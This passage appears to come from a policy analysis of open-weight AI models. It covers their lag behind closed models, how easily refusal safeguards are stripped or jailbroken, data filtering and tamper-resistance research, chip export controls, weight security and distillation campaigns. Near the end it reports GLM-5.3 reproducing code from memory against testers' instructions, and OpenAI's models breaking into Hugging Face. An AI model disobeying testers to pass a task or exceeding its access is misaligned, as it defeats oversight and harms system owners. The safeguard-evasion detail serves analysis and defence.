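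All these figures measure how old a capability was when open-weight models matched it, so they can't show how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would soon match the large jumps in hacking ability it had seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 that April.

Kimi K3, the next major open-weight model, did not match the leading models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests on 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though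 the network had no active defenders.

The evidence suggests that open-weight models are four to ten months behind publicly available closed models. The longer figures are more plausible for work that doesn't resemble a public test. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, for example. No recent measurement supports a lag of several years.

### How much ability a few months represents

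A lag of a given number of months means a larger gap in ability when AI improves faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the leading developer's models could complete tasks about 2^(*m*/3.6) times as long as those of a developer *m* months behind.

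| Lag | Factor in task length | Task length if the leader can do 24-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 11 hours |
| 7 months | 3.9 | 6 hours |
| 10 months | 6.9 | 3.5 hours |

These numbers are only an illustration. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the calculation assumes that open-weight models follow the same path as closed ones. The doubling time is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted a curve to METR's data and estimated a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, which would reduce the factor for a four-month lag to about 1.7. For hacking, Lyptus found that open-weight models were 5.7 months behind and that task length doubled in that time. By that measure, open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as the leaders.

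A shrinking lag does not necessarily mean that the leaders' advantage is shrinking. If task length doubled every 7.2 months, an eight-month lag would give leaders the same 2.2-fold advantage in task length as a four-month lag does now. thezvi describes Kimi K3 as fewer months behind than earlier open-weight models, but says that "the months are denser now". Keeping this advantage helps a careful developer that hopes to defend people with a better model, but other developers still reach any fixed level of ability a few months after the frontier does.

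### Running, modifying and building a model

People who download an open-weight model can run and modify it but, as Alexander points out, they lack the compute to build the next one. Running, modifying and building a model require very different resources.

Running the largest open-weight models takes much more than a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the model's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 AI chips. The makers of vLLM, a program for running models, recommend at least eight of Nvidia's very large GB300 chips. Mozilla describes such a model as open but says most of its holders can't run it. The sixteen H100 chips that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored don't have enough memory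 to hold the whole model at once.

Smaller models are easier to run but weaker. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Someone with modest hardware is therefore further behind than the usual four-month estimate suggests. The extra delay is still not very long, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

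People can also rent the hardware or pay a company to run the model. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that the price of running a model about as good as GPT-4 had fallen from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years. So cost will seldom stop a malicious person from running a model. But renting leaves a record with a company, which could refuse or report suspicious customers if it looked for them.

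Modifying a model can be a cheap adjustment, as with Stanford's Alpaca, which cost less than $600, or a large engineering project, as with Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to the company, as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, the base model was the same and every improvement came from further training. By October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index. A published model can therefore become more dangerous without anyone repeating the most expensive part of its training. However, Z.ai had experienced staff and knew its own model well, so most people who download a published model could not achieve as much.

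Building a successor requires large amounts of compute, data and engineering skill, which few organisations have. The lag figures measure how quickly the best of these organisations follow the leaders and publish what they make, but not how many other groups could do the same.

The malicious developers that Hendrycks and colleagues fear only need to run a model and perhaps remove its refusals. The right measure in their case is the time until somebody publishes a capable enough model, but general scores are a poor substitute for testing the particular ability they want. AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities. An open-weight model could be six months behind the leaders overall and already be good enough at biology, or match them on most tests and still be unable to help with laboratory work.

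Careless developers could cause harm at any of the three stages. A company that gives a downloaded model control of its computers only needs to be able to run the model. The developers in Bergal's scenarios train their own unsafe AGI, so they need the resources to build one. The short lag between leading models and downloadable ones is only weak evidence that many groups have those resources, because a firm that can run Kimi K3 on rented chips may be many years from being able to train anything like it.

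If AI could automate research, expertise would no longer be the main obstacle, because anyone who could run such a model could use it to work on a successor. The main obstacle would be compute, since the owner of one server could run only a few copies while a leading company ran many thousands. In a fast takeoff, a lag of a few months would also mean a much larger gap in capabilities than it does today.

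The present lag also depends on a few companies continuing to publish the weights of their best models. Chip restrictions might slow these companies down, and they could decide that selling access is more profitable. If they stopped publishing, people who only download models would fall further behind every month, but the companies and any government they supplied could stay as close to the frontier as before.

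## Whether technical safeguards survive outside the developer's control

An open-weight model a few months behind the frontier would worry people much less if nobody could use a downloaded copy to do serious harm. A developer can try to prevent such harm by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. Refusal training helps while the model runs on the company's own servers, but it offers very little protection once someone has the weights. Keeping dangerous knowledge out works better, though the best evidence comes from small models and from biology.

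### Why a hosted model's protections stay behind

A company that runs its own model can combine several protections. Refusal training adjusts the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. Separate programs called classifiers check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The company can also monitor how customers use the model and close suspicious accounts. A cleverly worded request may get past the refusals but still trigger a classifier, and a customer who tries a hundred wordings will stand out in the company's records.

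Even together, these protections are imperfect. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7 per cent, and at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 97 per cent of the time. A company can cut off a customer long before the fiftieth attempt, but no one monitors how many attempts a user makes on a private computer.

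Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a user who downloads a model can run it without the developer's classifiers, and that the developer cannot see what the user does. Only the refusal training comes with the weights, and a little further training can undo it. A malicious user does not need to do this training, because other people have already published thousands of text models with their safeguards removed. Careless users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they train it further for a harmless purpose.

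A hosting company can also withdraw a faulty version, as OpenAI did in April 2025 after outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120B in the same way, because people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues found that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more when the model is larger. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights, on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, both with and without safeguards. A regulator who tests only the published version, with its safeguards in place, will therefore underestimate the danger most for the most capable models.

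### How often GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 refuse

Some developers of open-weight models do little even to make them refuse harmful requests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on the nonprofit SaferAI's 2026 evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In hacking and biology, GLM-5.2 was at most a few months behind two leading American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

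CAISI found a smaller difference in its own tests. GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks on software. They blocked some sensitive biology questions, but fewer than American models did. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to trick with clever wording than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how well the model resists such tricks.

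Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety and security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, still bypassed the model's refusals between 64 and 100 per cent of the time using simple techniques. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the security firm Irregular reached a similar result. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once.

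Better refusals would have put off some casual misusers and protected Z.ai's own hosted service. They would have done little against a group willing to modify the weights or download a version someone else had modified.

### Training a model that never learns the dangerous material

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove it. "Unlearning" methods try to remove the knowledge from a trained model, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that they tend to hide it instead. In one case, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples defeated a leading method.

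In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They first removed documents related to biological threats from the training text of some models and left the text unfiltered for the others.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list and flagged any document that contained at least two of them. More than 90 per cent contained fewer than two and were kept. A small language model then read the flagged documents and decided which were really about dangerous biology. This second stage took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped it and removed every flagged document, 8 to 9 per cent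 of the total.

The researchers tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions measure background knowledge that could be relevant to a weapon, not the ability to make one. Many were too easy to guess, since always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that did not show the options together. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

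O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. For comparison, they tried the same on a model protected by "circuit-breaking", which is applied after ordinary training and disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics.

| Challenge | Filtered training data | Circuit-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on harmless text | Protection held | Protection soon failed |
| Further training on the risky biology text | Held for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Failed far sooner |
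| A passage containing the answer | Failed | Held |
| Further training and a passage together | Failed | Failed |

Filtering withstood over ten times as much further training as the older methods. The two methods also made up for some of each other's weaknesses, but a model with both still failed the last challenge.

Ten thousand steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms. The extra training took about 17 hours on two chips, and its 300 million tokens were about 0.05 per cent of the model's original training text. O'Brien and colleagues note that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time. The comparatively harmless collection they used cost over $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and a truly dangerous one would need rarer expertise.

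An attacker might instead let the model search the web or give it scientific papers. A person who can find the right paper could read it without AI, so the filter still removes some of the help a model would give. But a capable model may be much better than a novice at combining many papers. Casper and colleagues know of no direct comparison, on complex real tasks, between a large model that lacks knowledge of a subject but can search and one that already has that knowledge.

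The experiment also doesn't show whether filtering works for frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models tested, which were weak even for their size. Larger models may infer dangerous facts from harmless text, or learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues report that one form of filtering had proved ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that developers seldom publish enough detail to explain such differences.

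Training the model on false information did not help. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI rewrite the biology documents with errors and added the altered documents to the training text. Models trained on them often scored higher on the dangerous questions than models trained without any text on the subject, perhaps because they had learned enough biology to guess well.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the harder case of hacking

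In October 2026, Moonshot filtered the training material for Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the most capable open-weight models. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking material from the text used in a middle stage of training and from the practice tasks on which the model later learned by trial and error, but kept general programming.

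Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without filtering scored 90.5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The previous model scored 33 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Filtering therefore doubled the failure rate but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since the previous model, and people who downloaded the new model still got one far better at hacking than its predecessor.

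Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a frontier target in Toner's terms. Moonshot can meet this target with every release while the hacking ability of models that anyone can download keeps rising.

Biology is easier to filter than hacking because its dangerous knowledge consists largely of precise facts, found in a small share of documents that use distinctive words, and most customers never need it. Hacking depends on general programming skill, which is one of the main things customers pay for, and a model must be able to recognise a flaw to repair it. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the abilities for which nobody yet knows how well filtering can separate harmful from beneficial uses.

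Hacking attempts can also be run and checked immediately on a computer, while much of biology requires a laboratory. That makes hacking ability easier to restore through further training, which is how Z.ai improved GLM-5.3. Moonshot's scores are for Kimi K3.1 Pro as released, so they don't show how much work a skilled group would need to restore what the company left out.

Filtering biology text out of a model's training data hinders scientists as well as terrorists. A company that hosts its model can reduce the harm to scientists by giving approved researchers access to a separate database of the missing text. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit access this way, because any user can give the model the same papers.

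### Tamper-resistant training

Other researchers try to make a model's safeguards withstand modification. In tamper-resistant training, developers typically simulate attacks on the model during training and adjust its weights to make the attacks less effective. Casper and colleagues think enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic goal is to make this require a lot of training and data.

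Removing a model's safeguards through further training remained cheap in 2025 and 2026. Inventors of methods to prevent this often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers attacked these methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. The more resistant methods also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. According to Casper and colleagues, even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

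The gap between inventors' and outsiders' results is partly a problem of measurement. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis in the field because each research group chooses its own attacks and measures of success. The paper offers a common test and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Without a common test, a developer can honestly report that a safeguard resists attack after trying only the attacks it was built to resist. Few developers report any tampering tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of hostile training before release.

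Newer work also tries to stop a model from learning something dangerous later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) examines whether a released model can remain generally useful but resist acquiring one chosen ability from new data. It also cites evidence that a well-protected model's answers can help someone draw harmful abilities out of another model. If so, a careful company's safeguards may not prevent its own model from contributing to misuse elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards built into open-weight models as promising but still at an early stage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers have not yet shown mathematically verifiable limits on a model's behaviour at frontier scale.

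A developer could instead withhold part of the model. Under "split deployment", users run some of the model's layers on their own computers and the developer runs the rest, which lets the developer watch for misuse or withdraw the service. The constant communication this requires makes the model slower, and users may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Developers could also publish the weights in encrypted form, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of weights, far fewer than any leading model has. Casper and colleagues regard these arrangements mainly as steps before a full release that give a developer time to look for unexpected dangers.

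### Developers who decline to use safeguards

All these methods depend on the developer choosing to use them. Within the same few months, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training and Z.ai deliberately added some, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. A criminal can download whichever model is more useful. Filtering one model therefore protects the public only until another developer publishes an equally capable model without a filter, which the measured lags suggest could take months. A group that trains its own model for a malicious purpose would have no reason to filter it.

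Wider adoption depends partly on the alignment tax. The tax may be low for biology, since the filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 per cent of the training computation and did no measurable harm to other abilities. A developer that doesn't want to help terrorists could adopt such a filter without being legally required to. The tax is higher for hacking, because a company that removes hacking ability from its model loses customers who want to secure their own software. Tools that distinguish harmful from harmless documents more accurately would reduce the tax in both cases.

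Where the cost remains high, reluctant developers will probably act only if the law requires it, and existing rules mostly don't. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers reviews of some closed models for hacking risks but so far does not cover open ones, and that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Chinese rules concentrate on political content and social stability. However, The Indian Express reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI that generates malicious software and restrictions on tools that use AI to find flaws. Such rules could apply to Z.ai and Moonshot, which American law can hardly reach.

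A law would still depend on technical work. If it required only that a model refuse dangerous requests, a developer could comply with safeguards that users could remove in an afternoon. A more useful law would require developers to test what the model can do after determined people have modified it, and to withhold the weights if the modified model is too dangerous. Regulators would need reliable tampering tests to enforce this, and someone would have to check models from developers who don't cooperate.

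Even a perfect filter on training data would do little to make a capable agent follow its user's intentions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. Other researchers had removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick, perhaps because a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reached correct answers by reproducing computer code from memory after the testers had told it not to. Removing virology from its training data would not have prevented this. If a careless company gave such a model control of its computers, the model could still delete files or work around restrictions to finish a task, although a model with weaker hacking skills would have fewer ways to break into anyone else's computers.

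## Whether controls on chips, model weights and access hold

A downloaded model keeps few of its original safeguards, so governments and companies also try to limit who can get training chips, model weights, or accounts on hosted models. Anthropic has begun to slow some of its own work and wants laws that would slow its rivals too. By late 2026, some of these measures seemed to be slowing large Chinese companies. They hinder small groups much less if those groups only want to run a model someone else has published.

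### Export controls and rented chips

AI chips are physical goods from a few suppliers, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024. The range is so wide because the chips were hard to trace after they were sold.

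Chinese companies, which could not buy the most advanced chips, also found an apparently legal way to rent time on them in other countries (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). A 2023 rule banned exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

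A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, was meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. It exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the chips are for an American-owned company.

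The rule applies only above the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, which leaves room for fairly serious work. Running at 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 of these chips would need a little over seven months to do the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open-weight model of January 2026, and about seven years for GPT-5. The rule therefore mainly affects companies that want to keep up with the frontier.

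Moonshot is one of the Chinese developers most exposed to US chip controls. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story in The Business Times based on unnamed sources, reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on, mostly abroad, and data centres in China could not make up the loss. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027.

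If each new model were still as close to the frontier on release, doubling the interval between releases would raise the average lag of Moonshot's best model by three months. But the forecast assumes a complete loss of access. The bureau will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the American government's term for AI.) Moonshot is also trying to rent more chips in Europe, though the rule applies there too.

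Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, is also late. The company had planned to release it in November 2026, but one source told Reuters that the rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large, so better methods may make up for some of the missing chips.

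Chinese chips could replace more of those that American controls restrict. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Z.ai and DeepSeek had been working with Huawei on systems that use its processors, while Moonshot and Alibaba relied more on Nvidia chips abroad. Triolo called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, American controls will lose much of their effect.

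The rule also has a legal weakness. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that providing computing power was not subject to export rules. It had also supported a bill to give it the authority it now claims. A data centre could cite that history in court. However, the bureau can threaten to cut off an uncooperative data centre's future supply of chips, which may matter more to the owner than winning the case.

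### Finding chips and seeing what they do

Smuggling would be harder if each chip could prove its location. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. The method fails if a smuggler can extract the key and use it elsewhere, so the hardware must resist tampering.

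thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the Chip Security Act among three bills that Amodei supports. It would require exported chips to have some form of location check. Such a check would show that a chip had left Malaysia for China, but it would reveal nothing about a chip that stayed in Malaysia and worked for a Chinese customer.

Detecting remote use requires checks on customers. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not say, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also covers chips that are already installed if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. These checks catch a customer that gives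 its real name, but might miss one that uses a chain of shell companies.

Governments can find the largest clusters without anyone's help. A hundred thousand H100s and their cooling need well over 100 megawatts, so the buildings and power lines show up in satellite images and grid records. A cluster of 750 needs about one megawatt, no more than many industrial sites use.

It is hard to tell whether a cluster of chips is training a model or serving customers. Training usually keeps all the chips busy on one job and makes them exchange data constantly, while serving customers consists of many small, separate jobs. But recent models learn partly by making many attempts at a task and keeping what works, which looks much like serving customers. Inspectors would probably need records from the chips themselves and a way to check that nobody had altered those records.

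More efficient training weakens the rule's threshold, as it does the chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At the same threefold yearly rate, 28 chips will be able to do in three years what 750 can do now. Governments will still be able to see the clusters that train the best models of the day, because those clusters keep growing.

Training across several sites makes the problem worse. In ordinary training, chips share their results after every step, so they have to be close together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their changes over the internet. Four sites with 700 chips each could do Kimi K2.5's computation in about two months, if the slow connections didn't make training less efficient.

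Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the American rule adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. That should catch one company that splits its chips among several buildings. But if four unrelated companies owned the sites, each might see only an ordinary customer below the threshold.

### How well companies can protect weights

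RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack the systems that hold a model's weights. It defined five security levels based on which attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the company could probably stop | Typical budget for one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker making a modest effort | Up to $10,000 |
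| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Level 3 on RAND's security scale would stop most of the terrorists and criminals whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep out. RAND concluded in 2024 that companies could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need governments' help to do so.

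Companies have since claimed less protection than level 5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard with more than 100 measures, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The standard was meant to stop most criminal groups, but it did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

One of those measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At a gigabit per second, a thief could send out a file the size of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. At a megabit per second, it would take nearly five months, giving the company far more time to notice. Text answers contain little data, so a tight limit need not affect customers much.

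In November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model, partly to improve its security. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had set up restricted computing environments for its most sensitive weights and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That is a lot of work, but it does not establish which attackers Anthropic can now stop. The company may have found so many problems because it searched unusually thoroughly or because its systems had unusually many. The delay suggests that Anthropic did not consider its existing security good enough for its next model.

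RAND's security levels describe human attackers, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which suggests that a developer may also have to protect a model's weights from the model itself.

American law leaves most of the protection of model weights to the companies. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export-control category for the weights of some advanced models, but the government never enforced it. Morrison Foerster notes that a November 2026 rule removed it. A ban on exporting weights would not have stopped thieves, though it might have given companies a legal reason to protect their weights better.

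### Customer checks and staged release

Besides checking and monitoring its customers, a company that hosts its own models can give a new one to a few trusted organisations first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter article critical of Anthropic, Amodei later wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In November Anthropic also postponed the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better.

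Staged release can keep a dangerous capability from ordinary criminals, but only until someone publishes an equally capable open-weight model. Going by the measured lags between closed and open models, that takes less than a year. Staged release also requires a reliable technical method for telling misuse from legitimate work, which the closed models that Hugging Face tried did not have.

Staged release does little to slow a rival state, whose companies are building their own models, but it does give those companies less to copy. The more people can use a model, the more easily another developer can collect its answers for distillation.

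### Action against unauthorised distillation

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for distillation campaigns it attributed to at least seven Chinese companies (Infobae, *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto*, 2026). In these figures, an exchange is one request to Claude and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | How it got the answers |
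|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | More than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, with the same instruction in every request |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July | Partly by secretly forwarding its own customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | By forwarding requests from users of other companies' programming tools |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June and July | Partly through 273 accounts that it used in rotation |

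The copiers mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its final answer, because a model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Alibaba used a fixed instruction to make Claude write out these steps. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its Qwen model, and also used Claude as a research tool for developing its training systems. Blocking distillation would not stop Alibaba from using Claude for research unless the company also lost its accounts.

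Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's improvements came from distillation. But others have made similar accusations. OpenAI says it stopped an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that two days before Anthropic's report, the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies, including all four in the table.

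Some campaigns are harder to spot than others. At its peak, Alibaba made almost three million requests a day, or more than 800 per account if it had about 3,500 accounts. All the requests contained the same instruction, which Anthropic used to trace them to a single campaign. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day per account, and real people had written them. Each of these accounts looks much like an ordinary customer's, so Anthropic has to find links between accounts.

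Better defences seem to have had some effect. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to copy the hacking skills of Anthropic's Fable model, found it too well protected and switched to an older model, Opus 4.6. One of Reuters' sources said safeguards against distillation contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. Another said Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because it was finding it harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. One company's defences may therefore send copiers to its competitors, and the least protected leading model determines how much they can learn.

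Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that action against distillation will probably affect Chinese companies sooner than chip controls will. Distillation helps mostly with the later training that improves an existing model, while a new flagship model needs a large initial training run and therefore many chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* estimates that the restrictions together could widen China's lag from between three and six months to about nine. This is a rough guess, made only weeks after the new chip rule.

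### How slowing down uses up a lead

The remaining measure restrains the leading developers themselves. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed a law requiring this.

Its most specific proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. Safety research would be exempt, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while its smaller-scale research continues.

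A developer that slows down alone loses part of its lead over rivals. CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. The delay could put a less careful rival in front at the most dangerous moment.

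The delay may gain much less time than it appears to. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate each measure's effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate |
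|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later | Superintelligence arrives 126 days later (with a 60-day wait) |

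The training delay achieves little in the model because the company's other research continues. Lifland gives the figure as a median and thinks it is slightly too low. The waiting periods work better because they apply to every new AI model and the delays add up. But they do not stop progress, because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

All these estimates come from one model and are very uncertain. Lifland also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Even so, a delay of 126 days is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for.

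A law that applied to all the leading American companies would not put one behind another, but all of them would still lose ground to developers abroad. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a 12-month lead over China, or about two thirds of a six-month lead. The actual loss might be smaller, because companies that copy the leaders would have less to copy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He wants export controls to continue while American companies slow down, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he also wants limits on China's remote use of data centres. These restrictions complement the slowdown because they lengthen the American lead that it shortens. If the restrictions really added three months to China's lag, they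 would offset most of the four months that the 60-day wait might take from that lead.

They would not allow much more than that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the whole American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. The disagreement is mainly about how long alignment research will take. A domestic law might be enough if researchers need only a few more months, but no realistic lead would cover a decade of research.

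Outsiders also need a way to check that a company has slowed down. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or can confirm the new one, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety research during the 14 days. The newsletter still believes that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in a filing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

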